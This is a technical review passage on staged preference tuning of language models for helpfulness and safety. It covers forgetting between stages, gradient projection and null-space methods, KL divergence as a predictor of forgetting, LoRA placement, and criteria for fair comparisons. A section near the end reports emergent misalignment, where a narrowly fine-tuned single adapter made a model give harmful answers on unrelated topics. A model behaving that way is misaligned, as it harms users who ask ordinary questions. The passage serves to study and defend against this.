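The order of the stages matters when training stops before the optimum, as it usually does. For example, the second stage might get only halfway and apply the square root of each multiplier. The model would then give instructions without warnings 39% of the time if safety came second, but 14% if helpfulness did.

A developer also has to infer the rewards from a limited number of preference pairs. Wachi and colleagues derived upper limits on how much the resulting errors can reduce the model's helpfulness or make it violate the safety threshold. These limits grow exponentially with the errors divided by β, so a small β, which lets the model move further from its reference, can also magnify the effect of these errors.

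The ideal solution sets the probability of each response to each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training it to refuse a dangerous request may therefore also make it refuse a harmless one.

Finally, the second dataset may not include examples of the first behaviour. Ideally, a safety stage leaves the relative odds of two equally safe responses unchanged, so the model still prefers the more helpful one. But the DPO loss is computed only on the current dataset, so if the safety pairs contain no programming questions, the loss does not penalise the model for getting worse at answering them.

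### Stepwise alignment with a new reference

Wachi and colleagues' method, SACPO, applies the proof almost directly. The first stage is ordinary DPO. The second stage uses the loss

loss = −log σ( (β/λ) · ( log[π(y_w|x)/π₁(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π₁(y_l|x)] ) )

where y_w is now the safer response of the pair. Compared with the first stage, only the reference and the constant in front have changed. The reference is the only thing that holds the helpfulness training in place, and a larger λ weakens its hold. With β = 0.1 and λ = 10, for example, the second stage runs at 0.01. Either stage can also use KTO, which needs no pairs, so the two datasets need not share a format or a set of prompts.

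In 2024, a common way to train for both goals at once was Safe RLHF, which fits separate reward and safety models and adjusts λ while PPO trains the language model. Wachi and colleagues compared SACPO with it on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early assistant model, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons in which people ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Running DPO for helpfulness and then for safety made the model much safer and slightly less helpful than the first stage alone. The resulting model had higher win rates against the starting model than Safe RLHF did on both measures. Running KTO first and DPO second also worked well, but DPO followed by KTO did much worse, and Wachi and colleagues could not explain why.

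This comparison does not isolate the effect of training in stages, because Safe RLHF also uses a different algorithm. Isolating it would require running DPO on both goals at once with the same data. The prompt sets were also small. A win rate near 50% on 83 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about ±11 percentage points.

Reversing the order generally gave models of similar quality, as expected from the proof, but the results differed noticeably when the second stage's constraint was at its weakest setting, 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, or that DPO may not have reached it. They also set β to 0.1 when helpfulness came first and to 0.01 when safety came first, so order was not the only difference between the runs.

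Choosing λ is difficult because each value requires another training run. Wachi and colleagues therefore trained one model with a deliberately large λ and averaged its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model in different proportions. This balanced helpfulness and safety better than averaging two models tuned separately for those goals.

### Adding the earlier preference to the loss

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, included the first preference explicitly in the second stage's loss. For each pair in the second dataset, let φ₁ be the amount by which the first stage raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Let φ₂ be the same quantity for the second stage so far. Their method, SPO, uses

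loss = −log σ(β·φ₂ − α·β·φ₁)

The two models that determine φ₁ are frozen, so φ₁ is fixed for each pair. It is positive if the first stage favoured the same response as the second dataset, and negative if it favoured the other one. Each pair's influence on the training step is proportional to σ(α·β·φ₁ − β·φ₂), so pairs on which the two preferences agree have more influence. Lou and colleagues set both α and β to 0.1. At the start of the second stage, when φ₂ = 0, a pair with φ₁ = 20 has a weight of 0.55 and a pair with φ₁ = −20 has a weight of 0.45. In plain sequential DPO, where α = 0, both weights are 0.5. The extra term reduces the influence of a conflicting pair, but that pair still trains the model towards the response preferred in the second dataset.

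In the ideal case, SPO's second stage produces the solution for the first reward weighted by 1 + α, plus the second reward. Plain sequential DPO would already give the first reward a weight of 1, so with α = 0.1, SPO raises it only to 1.1. A large difference between the two methods in practice is therefore probably due to departures from the ideal case.

Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. They made the two goals conflict by adding harmless but unhelpful refusals to the data. GPT-4 scored the responses in both orders. The table gives SPO's win rates against three alternatives, and some of the differences are large. Anything above 50% favours SPO.

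| Test questions | Plain sequential DPO, 7B | Plain sequential DPO, 13B | Mixed DPO, 7B | Mixed DPO, 13B | Safe RLHF, 7B | Safe RLHF, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, helpfulness | 81.5% | 81.5% | 87.3% | 59.9% | 77.7% | 82.8% |
| AlpacaEval, helpfulness | 78.0% | 81.5% | 77.9% | 59.0% | 64.9% | 74.4% |
| HH, harmlessness | 41.9% | 57.5% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 53.1% |
| SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 40.5% | 54.3% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 51.3% |

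At 7 billion parameters, SPO kept far more helpfulness than plain sequential DPO but learned less harmlessness, so part of its advantage comes from balancing the two goals differently. At 13 billion, it did better on both. Lou and colleagues report that the larger model trained with plain sequential DPO had overfitted to harmlessness and gave extremely simple answers.

Mixed DPO is the closest of the three to joint training with the same algorithm, but it was a weak baseline. Lou and colleagues combined the two rankings into one by putting harmlessness first, and when both responses were harmless they picked the winner at random. Those pairs could have taught helpfulness without any conflict, but their random labels added only noise. The results therefore don't show that SPO beats well-designed joint training.

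A separate test with artificial preferences shows forgetting more clearly. Lou and colleagues made up four tokens and trained a model in four stages, each rewarding the presence of one token. The goals did not conflict, since one response could contain all four tokens. After the last stage, plain sequential DPO produced the fourth token in 99.7% of responses, but the first three in only 10.7%, 1.3% and 0%. With SPO, the rates were 98.0%, 77.7%, 64.7% and 83.3%, and about half of the responses contained all four. The later stages added the earlier tokens to preferred and rejected responses with the same low probability, so the data did not penalise them. A model can evidently forget a behaviour simply because later stages do not reinforce it.

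The effects were much smaller with real preferences. When Lou and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity in turn, SPO did somewhat better than plain sequential DPO on the first three goals, with win rates of 57.3%, 55.3% and 57.6%, and no better on the last, with a win rate of 49.4%.

### How much the order matters

SACPO and SPO date from 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested plain sequential DPO on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with four datasets and both training orders for each. They trained LoRA matrices in every layer and used the model from the start of each stage as that stage's reference.

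The table shows relative preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the tuned model favours the preferred response more strongly than the original model did. A model that had learned nothing would score 50%.

| Dataset and order | First goal after stage 1 | First goal after stage 2 | Second goal after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
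| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback, instructions then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

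The second stage caused forgetting on some datasets but not others. On HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, it erased 6 to 11 points of the gains from the first stage. On UltraFeedback, it improved performance on the first goal, probably because the goals overlap. Training on instruction following alone had already raised honesty to 84.3%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training helpfulness second preserved harmlessness, but training harmlessness second lowered helpfulness by about ten points. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the harmlessness signal in that dataset.

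The finished models differed much less than these losses suggest. Reversing the order changed final accuracy on either goal by at most 3.8 points, and by less than 2.5 points in six of the eight cases. Each result comes from a single training run, tested on roughly 420 to 1,000 pairs, so chance could explain most of these gaps. Training for harmlessness before helpfulness gave slightly higher final scores on both goals in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which is weak evidence for that order. Accuracy on fixed responses also does not show how the models would answer by themselves.

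*STAGE* (2026) extends the comparison of orders to fifteen goals, using an adapted version of SPO that runs from easy to hard or hard to easy. Its stages use different data sources as stand-ins for the goals, so an effect of order could come from the change of source as well as the change of goal.

Safety can also rise and fall from stage to stage in released models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the ordinary assistant gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised the rate in both the ordinary assistant and the reasoning version, and reinforcement learning then lowered the ordinary assistant's rate to 3.9%. Each stage had its own data and objective, so we can't tell from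 these checkpoints whether a different order would have been safer.

### Do the stages pull against each other?

If forgetting comes from direct conflict, the second stage's gradient should point against the first goal's gradient. Bhandari and colleagues measured the cosine between the two during the second stage. The gradients were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs, yet accuracy on the first goal fell by up to 11 points. Like the special-token test, this suggests that neglect or gradual drift can cause more forgetting than direct conflict. However, the measurements cover only a few steps per run and one fixed batch of pairs for the earlier goal.

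Their other measurement adds little. After the first stage, the LoRA matrices moved almost at right angles to the vector of their first-stage values, by 4.5% to 16.1% of that vector's length. The length was between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run, although the runs differed greatly in data and number of steps, so it probably comes mostly from the matrices' random starting values. Almost any update would be at right angles to those.

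These results raise a problem for methods that protect an earlier behaviour by removing the part of each gradient that opposes it. At a cosine of −0.007, that part is only 0.7% of the gradient's length, so removing it should change very little.

### Projecting safety updates away from general ability

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, nevertheless report sizeable effects from such a method, OGPSA, which protects general ability instead of an earlier preference. Every few steps, they computed the loss gradients on small sets of examples for helpfulness and truthfulness. They then removed from each safety gradient its component in the plane spanned by those two gradients, which keeps the protected losses constant to first order. Unlike the remedy in *SAVeR²*, which removes a component only if it is harmful, OGPSA also removes components that would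 help.

The tests used 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, SimpleQA covers short factual questions, and IFEval covers instruction following. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks.

| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 56.59 | 15.80 | 1.90 | 71.07 | 67.28 |
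| Two plain stages | 99.87 | 59.40 | 0.28 | 69.00 | 43.25 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.73 | 17.60 | 4.05 | 66.71 | 59.15 |
| With weights averaged | 83.29 | 36.00 | 1.04 | 70.21 | 62.11 |
| With OGPSA | 94.48 | 45.80 | 3.28 | 70.00 | 57.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.83 | 16.00 | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
| Two plain stages | 95.53 | 65.80 | 0.53 | 72.14 | 51.94 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.16 | 35.20 | 3.49 | 70.86 | 56.93 |
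| With weights averaged | 73.44 | 50.00 | 1.62 | 72.93 | 60.44 |
| With OGPSA | 97.14 | 63.60 | 3.03 | 70.64 | 63.96 |

The Qwen results are good evidence for the method. OGPSA recovered nearly all of the loss in instruction following. Safety stayed close to that of plain staged training, but the MMLU score was 1.5 points lower. On Llama, OGPSA recovered more than half of the loss on IFEval, but the model also gained less safety, so some of the benefit may come from learning less.

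Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarize the result as an average gain over the starting model, which on Llama was 19.74% with the plain stages and 32.98% with OGPSA. They rightly warn readers not to rely on this average alone. It averages percentage changes over ten tests, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. On SimpleQA, the plain stages scored 0.28 and OGPSA scored 3.28. That difference adds 15.8 points to OGPSA's lead, more than the whole lead of 13.2, so the plain stages would have the higher average without SimpleQA.

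The protection also covers only the abilities the developer chooses to measure. In a test with DPO alone on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.94 when projecting away from helpfulness examples, compared with 3.17 for truthfulness examples. When the team computed the directions only once, the score was 1.50, no better than without projection. These ability gradients may conflict with safety training more than Bhandari and colleagues' preference gradients conflicted with each other, which would explain why the projection had an effect.

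### Updates that leave chosen inputs unaffected

Null-space methods use a stronger condition than OGPSA. Let the columns of K be the representations that enter a weight matrix W when the model processes general text. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK

and the matrix produces the same output for those inputs as before. For example, if general text activates only the first of two inputs, training can change the weight on the second without affecting the output. Unlike a first-order argument, this holds for updates of any size. In practice, general text uses nearly every direction at least slightly, so developers have to treat the weakest directions as if they were unused.

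Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied this condition to a safety stage with GRPO. Their method, NSPO, takes K from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, and drops the KL penalty. They compared it with eight alternatives on two instruct models. The table's two safety columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. "Safety DPO" is DPO on the safety labels. W-DOOR and BFPO are other safety-training methods.

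| Model and training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 7.50 | 34.15 | 75.44 | 27.55 | 96.15 |
| Safety DPO | 5.67 | 14.83 | 62.55 | 22.85 | 93.60 |
| W-DOOR | 2.81 | 30.46 | 71.11 | 20.11 | 91.61 |
| BFPO | 4.16 | 29.73 | 78.32 | 28.10 | 97.20 |
| NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 76.42 | 27.10 | 93.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 13.83 | 41.88 | 81.65 | 74.80 | 94.35 |
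| Safety DPO | 18.33 | 40.91 | 80.67 | 74.27 | 94.47 |
| W-DOOR | 0.51 | 15.00 | 57.85 | 37.15 | 75.96 |
| BFPO | 11.33 | 34.31 | 83.85 | 74.55 | 95.22 |
| NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 81.96 | 75.05 | 94.33 |

Two comparisons are between models of similar safety. On Qwen, NSPO and W-DOOR were about equally safe on HarmBench, but W-DOOR lost 24 points on GSM8K and NSPO lost none. On Llama, safety DPO and NSPO had similar results on SORRY-Bench, but safety DPO lost 13 points on GSM8K. However, Llama's AlpacaEval score fell by about three points with NSPO.

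These comparisons use different algorithms, so Niu and colleagues also ran GRPO without a constraint and with the usual KL penalty. Without a constraint, the models became safe but lost general ability. The KL penalty preserved their ability but greatly reduced the gain in safety. NSPO did well on both. This is the best evidence that the direction of the update matters, not only its size.

However, the tested abilities closely matched the protected ones. For example, GSM8K supplied both the mathematics examples in K and one of the tests. Raising the number of examples in K from 500 to 2,000 preserved more ability but made the models less safe, because it left fewer directions available for safety training.

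### Separating three preferences by direction

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, used projection between preference stages, in the order harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. They decomposed the first stage's LoRA update into directions ranked by strength, then confined the later updates to the weak ones. On a Llama 3 model trained with UltraFeedback data, the final scores were:

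| Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 46.73 | 50.00 | 53.41 |
| DPO | 52.69 | 70.93 | 67.03 |
| MODPO, which combines the goals in one loss | 56.46 | 71.42 | 65.79 |
| SPO | 58.42 | 71.08 | 64.22 |
| OrthAlign | 87.30 | 71.57 | 66.58 |

OrthAlign's model was far more harmless than the others and about equally helpful and truthful, so it can't have succeeded just by learning less in the later stages. SPO's lead over plain DPO was small here, unlike its large wins in 2024. The comparison omits each model's harmless rate right after the first stage, so it is unclear how much harmlessness each model lost in later stages.

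In a two-goal test, adding the projection to plain DPO raised the harmless rate from 71.24 to 93.84 and the helpfulness win rate from 60.24 to 65.71. Adding it to SPO raised the helpfulness win rate from 61.24 to 67.28, a gain of 6.04, although the paper lists the gain as 0.04.

Lin, Xu and colleagues call the updates "mathematically non-interfering", which overstates the result. Their formula restricts the directions in which a later update can change a matrix's output, but a harmful request can still trigger that change, and the layers above then process the altered representation. NSPO comes closer to non-interference because it restricts which inputs an update responds to.

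### Combining stages with blocks

None of these stage-wise studies trained the first behaviour in one block of layers and the second in another. Bhandari and colleagues used the same LoRA matrices in every layer for both stages, and OrthAlign separates updates by direction within each matrix. Two experiments on layer choice come closer. Zhu, Zhang and Wang first taught a model to answer questions, then applied DPO only to its top or bottom layers. Abbes and colleagues trained two tasks one after the other, but in the same six layers.

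A direct test would train one preference in each block, repeat the training with the blocks swapped, and compare both results with training the two preferences in successive stages in a single block. With separate blocks, the second stage could not overwrite the first stage's weights, but it could still change their effect, because all layers modify the same representation.

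## Whether the location or the size of the update matters

Restricted tuning may cause fewer side effects only because it changes the model less. If so, a developer could get the same protection by training every layer for fewer steps or at a lower learning rate, without searching for the right block. Cai and colleagues' results on attention heads support this explanation, since training a random quarter of the heads recovered most of the lost ability and choosing the quarter by conflict score added much less.

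Testing this explanation requires comparing updates of equal size. Size can mean the number of trained parameters, how far the weights move, or how much the model's output changes, and an update can be small by one measure and large by another.

### KL divergence in the 2026 experiments

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Middle, which has adapters only in the middle third of the layers, changed the output less than All, which has them in every layer, but it also learned less. The KL divergence between the tuned and original models, measured on the preferred responses of held-out pairs, was 0.0063 for Middle and 0.0091 for All on Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.020 and 0.060 on Llama-3.1-8B. The average DPO margin was 0.039 for Middle and 0.048 for All on Qwen, and 0.092 and 0.151 on Llama.

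A rough calculation shows how much of the gap in KL comes from learning less. For a small update, the margin grows in proportion to the update. KL grows with the square of the update, because it is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative. To match Middle's margin on Llama, All's update would have to shrink to 61% of its size, and its KL would fall to about 0.022:

0.0918 / 0.1508 ≈ 0.61

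0.61² × 0.060 ≈ 0.022

Middle's actual KL was 0.020, almost the same. The table repeats the calculation for other blocks and for Matched, the capacity-matched control.

| Model and trained layers | Margin | KL | KL of All, shrunk to the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0–8 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen, 10–18 (Middle) | 0.039 | 0.0063 | 0.0060 |
| Qwen, 13–21 | 0.041 | 0.0041 | 0.0065 |
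| Qwen, 19–27 | 0.017 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Qwen, Matched | 0.017 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| Llama, 0–10 | 0.096 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Llama, 6–16 | 0.124 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Llama, 11–21 (Middle) | 0.092 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Llama, 21–31 | 0.031 | 0.0055 | 0.0026 |
| Llama, Matched | 0.075 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

By this estimate, Middle has no clear advantage over a smaller whole-model update on either model. The size of Middle's update is enough to explain its lower KL.

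Location still matters when the blocks are compared with each other. On Llama, layers 0–10 reached about the same margin as Middle with the same number of parameters, but their KL was 2.5 times as high. On Qwen, layers 13–21 had a slightly larger margin than Middle and a KL about a third lower. That block is also the only one in the table that clearly beats the shrunken All, though picking the best of eight blocks after the fact biases the comparison in its favor.

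On Llama, Middle and Matched happen to have almost the same KL (0.0201 and 0.0204), and Middle has the larger margin. The revision comes closest here to comparing methods at equal KL and equal parameters, and the margin favours concentrating the adapters. But both judges preferred Matched's responses, so the larger margin did not bring better answers.

The calculation assumes that All's updates are small enough for the simple scaling to hold, which is less certain on Llama. A researcher could test this assumption without new training by multiplying the trained adapters by 0.61 and remeasuring the margin and KL. The KL values cover only preferred responses from the preference dataset, so they don't measure how much the models changed on mathematics or translation.

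### A block that preserved its score by not learning

Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, with 6,766 training pairs. In this experiment, tuning every layer lowered the overall score given by Qwen3-Max, so there was a loss that a restricted update might prevent.

| Trained layers | Training loss, Qwen | Overall score, Qwen | Training loss, Llama | Overall score, Llama |
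|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.067 | – | 1.680 |
| All | 0.6621 | 2.903 | 0.6532 | 1.613 |
| Middle third | 0.6689 | 2.880 | 0.6663 | 1.582 |
| Block from an earlier search | 0.6671 | 2.933 | 0.6584 | 1.577 |
| Last third | 0.6929 | 3.047 | 0.6888 | 1.680 |

Training only the last third changed the scores little, but it also reduced the training loss far less than All did, so the scores alone are weak evidence that it is the safest place to train. On Qwen, the last third finished at 3.047, close to the original 3.067, while All fell to 2.903. However, its training loss was 0.6929, barely below the untrained 0.6931. That is less than 1% of All's loss reduction, so there was almost no update to cause side effects. On Llama, the last third achieved about 11% of All's reduction and its score did not change.

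The middle third did learn, achieving 78% of All's loss reduction on Qwen and 67% on Llama, but its final scores were slightly below All's on both models, so restricting the update to those layers gave no visible protection. This evidence is weak either way, because these exploratory runs used the earlier software and Chen and colleagues report no intervals for the scores.

### Low-rank training and forgetting

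LoRA allows a separate test of size, because lowering its rank shrinks the update in every layer. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with training all the weights (full training) on programming and mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction data. It also tested abilities the model already had, where a higher score means less forgetting. After training on code instructions, full training scored 0.414 and rank-64 LoRA scored 0.509. After continued pretraining on code, full training scored 0.545 and rank-256 LoRA scored 0.617.

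On mathematics, the advantage almost disappeared. After instruction training, rank-256 LoRA finished at 0.567 and full training at 0.559. Forgetting depended on the rank and tended to grow with longer training.

LoRA also learned less, which might be the only reason it forgot less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. However, at high learning rates LoRA forgot more than full training. Training fewer parameters therefore makes forgetting less likely but doesn't prevent it, and comparing methods at only one learning rate can rank them wrongly.

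More recent results also show that low rank alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA improved a model on a new task but substantially lowered its performance in the original domain. Penalizing changes that mattered for the original domain recovered roughly four percentage points, but stronger penalties slowed or reduced learning. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained assistants on new documents and found that LoRA often reduced forgetting but learned less from the documents.

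Padmanabhan and colleagues' results also suggest that the skills post-training improved most need the most protection. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's instruction following by nearly 15 points and its mathematics by more than 25. A skill's gain from post-training correlated with its loss from fine-tuning at about 0.9, while broad knowledge hardly changed. A test of interference that relies on a knowledge benchmark such as MMLU could therefore miss most of the damage.

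### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

If the change in output determines forgetting, the choice of layers matters only through its effect on KL. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the main evidence for this idea in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and then measured performance on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

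To find out why, they built an experiment small enough to train many networks to completion. They first trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence between the original and tuned networks on the new task explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the internal activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

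Shenfeld and colleagues then changed KL deliberately, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. In the digit task, any even digit is a correct label for an even image. When they chose the correct labels that required the least KL, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This shows that the choice of training data can reduce forgetting without freezing any layers, at least in a small network.

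They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own responses, which keeps the model near its starting point. SimPO, a preference method that used fixed responses in their experiment, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. DPO also usually trains on fixed responses, so it may have the same weakness, but they did not test it. They also did not compare updates to different layers. Two updates with the same KL, one to the middle third of the layers and one to all of them, could still cause different amounts of forgetting.

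At about the same time, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. The correlation between KL and the average drop in score on other tasks was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variance. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on general knowledge using its own correct answers, KL was 39.3 and the model lost 34.6 points on other tasks. With a larger model's answers, KL was higher (48.4) but the drop was smaller (28.9 points). They estimated KL from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

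Several papers from 2026 challenge the idea further:

- Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent reasoning tasks in turn. Reinforcement learning also forgot earlier tasks, and GRPO's KL penalty slowed new learning without preventing the loss.
- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on science questions. Supervised training did more damage to the attention heads that earlier abilities relied on, and KL in the output did not fully predict forgetting.
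- *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) examined models that control robots. Training on a model's own attempts was not sufficient to avoid forgetting, and LoRA and a large pretrained model also mattered.

Like Ouyang and colleagues' penalty, GRPO's covers only the prompts used in training, which Luo and colleagues blame for its failure. They prove a limit on forgetting that uses prompts from the old task instead:

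loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average KL per token between the old and new models on the old task. If the reward is accuracy, B is 1. For responses of up to 200 tokens, a KL of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points, since √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1. A KL of 0.0063, the value for Middle on Qwen, would allow a loss of up to 79 points. Even a small KL on prompts from the old task therefore guarantees little, although the actual loss may be far below the limit.

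KL on the new task can still be a useful warning of forgetting when the old and new tasks are similar. A developer who has examples of the old abilities can also penalize KL on that data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that this prevented forgetting better than continuing to train on the data. For restricted tuning, a lower KL on preference pairs does not replace direct tests of other behaviours.

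### Which weights need adapters

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) recommends putting adapters in all layers. The company trained Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each condition. With adapters in every layer, LoRA matched training all the weights on small and medium-sized datasets, and its best learning rate was about ten times as high.

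The experiments on placement compared types of weight matrix, not depths. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters in attention alone did considerably worse than rank-128 adapters in the MLPs alone, despite similar parameter counts (0.25 and 0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve results. The recommendation to include every layer is therefore not direct evidence against tuning only a middle block of layers. It also concerns how well models learn, since Thinking Machines measured loss and reward on the trained tasks and did not test forgetting or preference pairs.

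Both versions of hierarchical alignment search for a block using adapters in attention alone. The experiment, like Shi and colleagues' results, adds to the doubts about this approach.

Thinking Machines' analysis of learning rates also affects the comparison between Middle and Matched. LoRA usually multiplies its update by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant. The update is a sum of r terms of similar expected size, so dividing by r makes the first steps equally large at every rank. Chen and colleagues instead kept α/r at 2 for every rank. Matched has rank 5 or 6 in each layer and Middle has rank 16, so each of Matched's adapters started with steps about a third as large. Tripling α for Matched would add no parameters, and Matched might then perform as well as Middle.

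### One small adapter with broad effects

Tuning a single layer can change a model's behaviour on subjects outside the training data. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they trained a rank-1 adapter in one layer on a narrow set of harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It makes restricted tuning less attractive than it would be if changing a few layers affected only a few behaviours.

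Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the adapter on risky financial advice, then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. A judging model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The share of answers scoring below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence rose sharply after the training.

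The shared running representation makes this less surprising. If x is the input to the adapted matrix, a rank-1 adapter adds

c · b · (a · x)

to the matrix's output, where a and b are trained vectors and c is a constant. The added vector always lies along b, and only its strength depends on the input. Suppose a · x is 2 for a question about investments and 1.5 for a question about dinner guests. The second question then receives three quarters of the same push, and every later layer reads the result. The adapter stays narrow only if a · x is close to zero for everything outside the training topic, and nothing in ordinary training requires that.

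Measurements inside such models fit this account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the shifts on training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on unrelated test prompts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced which attention heads contributed to a direction associated with misalignment, and three of the five strongest heads were the same in every fine-tuned model. Different narrow datasets may therefore act through mechanisms the original model already has.

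An update with few parameters can still change the model a lot. Rao and colleagues multiplied the single adapter's output by 256, but used a factor of 2 in their version with adapters throughout the model. The single adapter has far fewer parameters, but the parameter count doesn't reflect this multiplier or the effect on later layers.

Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, so the model had changed mainly in how it answered harmless questions. Some results depended on superficial features of the data. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and keep it from becoming misaligned again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

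The experiment shows that freezing nearly all the weights does not guarantee narrow effects. It does not show that a local update is worse, because adapters throughout the model also produced misalignment. To guarantee narrow effects, a method has to control which inputs activate the update, as the null-space constraint in NSPO is meant to do.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of location would compare models that improved equally in the target behaviour. It would also compare them at equal KL, to see whether one location does less damage for the same change in output. These conditions can conflict, since one location may need a higher KL than another for the same gain. The best solution is to train several models for each location and plot damage against both gain and KL, so that readers can compare locations at any value of either.

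Equal parameter counts are also necessary, but they are not enough, as the problem with Matched's step size shows. Each option needs its own learning rate and several training seeds. Any pairwise judge should see each pair of answers in both orders. The researcher also has to test each behaviour separately against the original model.

The table applies these criteria to the two versions of hierarchical alignment. The last column gives an example of each practice from other work, some of which did not compare depths.

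| Criterion | October 2025 version | 2026 revision | Example from other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gain in the target behaviour | No | No | Lin and colleagues' trade-off curves |
| Equal KL | No | Reported, but not controlled | Shenfeld and colleagues, across training methods |
| Equal parameters | No | Yes, for Middle and Matched | Zhao and colleagues, nearly equal |
| Learning rate tuned for each option | Not reported | No, one rate for all | Thinking Machines, across types of matrix |
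| Several seeds | No | Three for loss, one for responses | Cai and colleagues, three reported |
| Answers judged in both orders | Not described | Yes, by both pairwise judges | Lou and colleagues, across stages |
| Separate behaviours tested against the original model | Only for whole-model DPO | Mostly an overall score | Cai and colleagues |

A fairer experiment need not take much compute. A researcher could train All and a few blocks with a suitable learning rate for each, then multiply the finished adapters by factors between 0 and 1, so that each run gives a curve of gain against other abilities kept. If a block kept more of the other abilities than All at the same gain, over several seeds, its location would matter. If the curves coincided, training only that block would protect the other abilities no better than making a smaller update.
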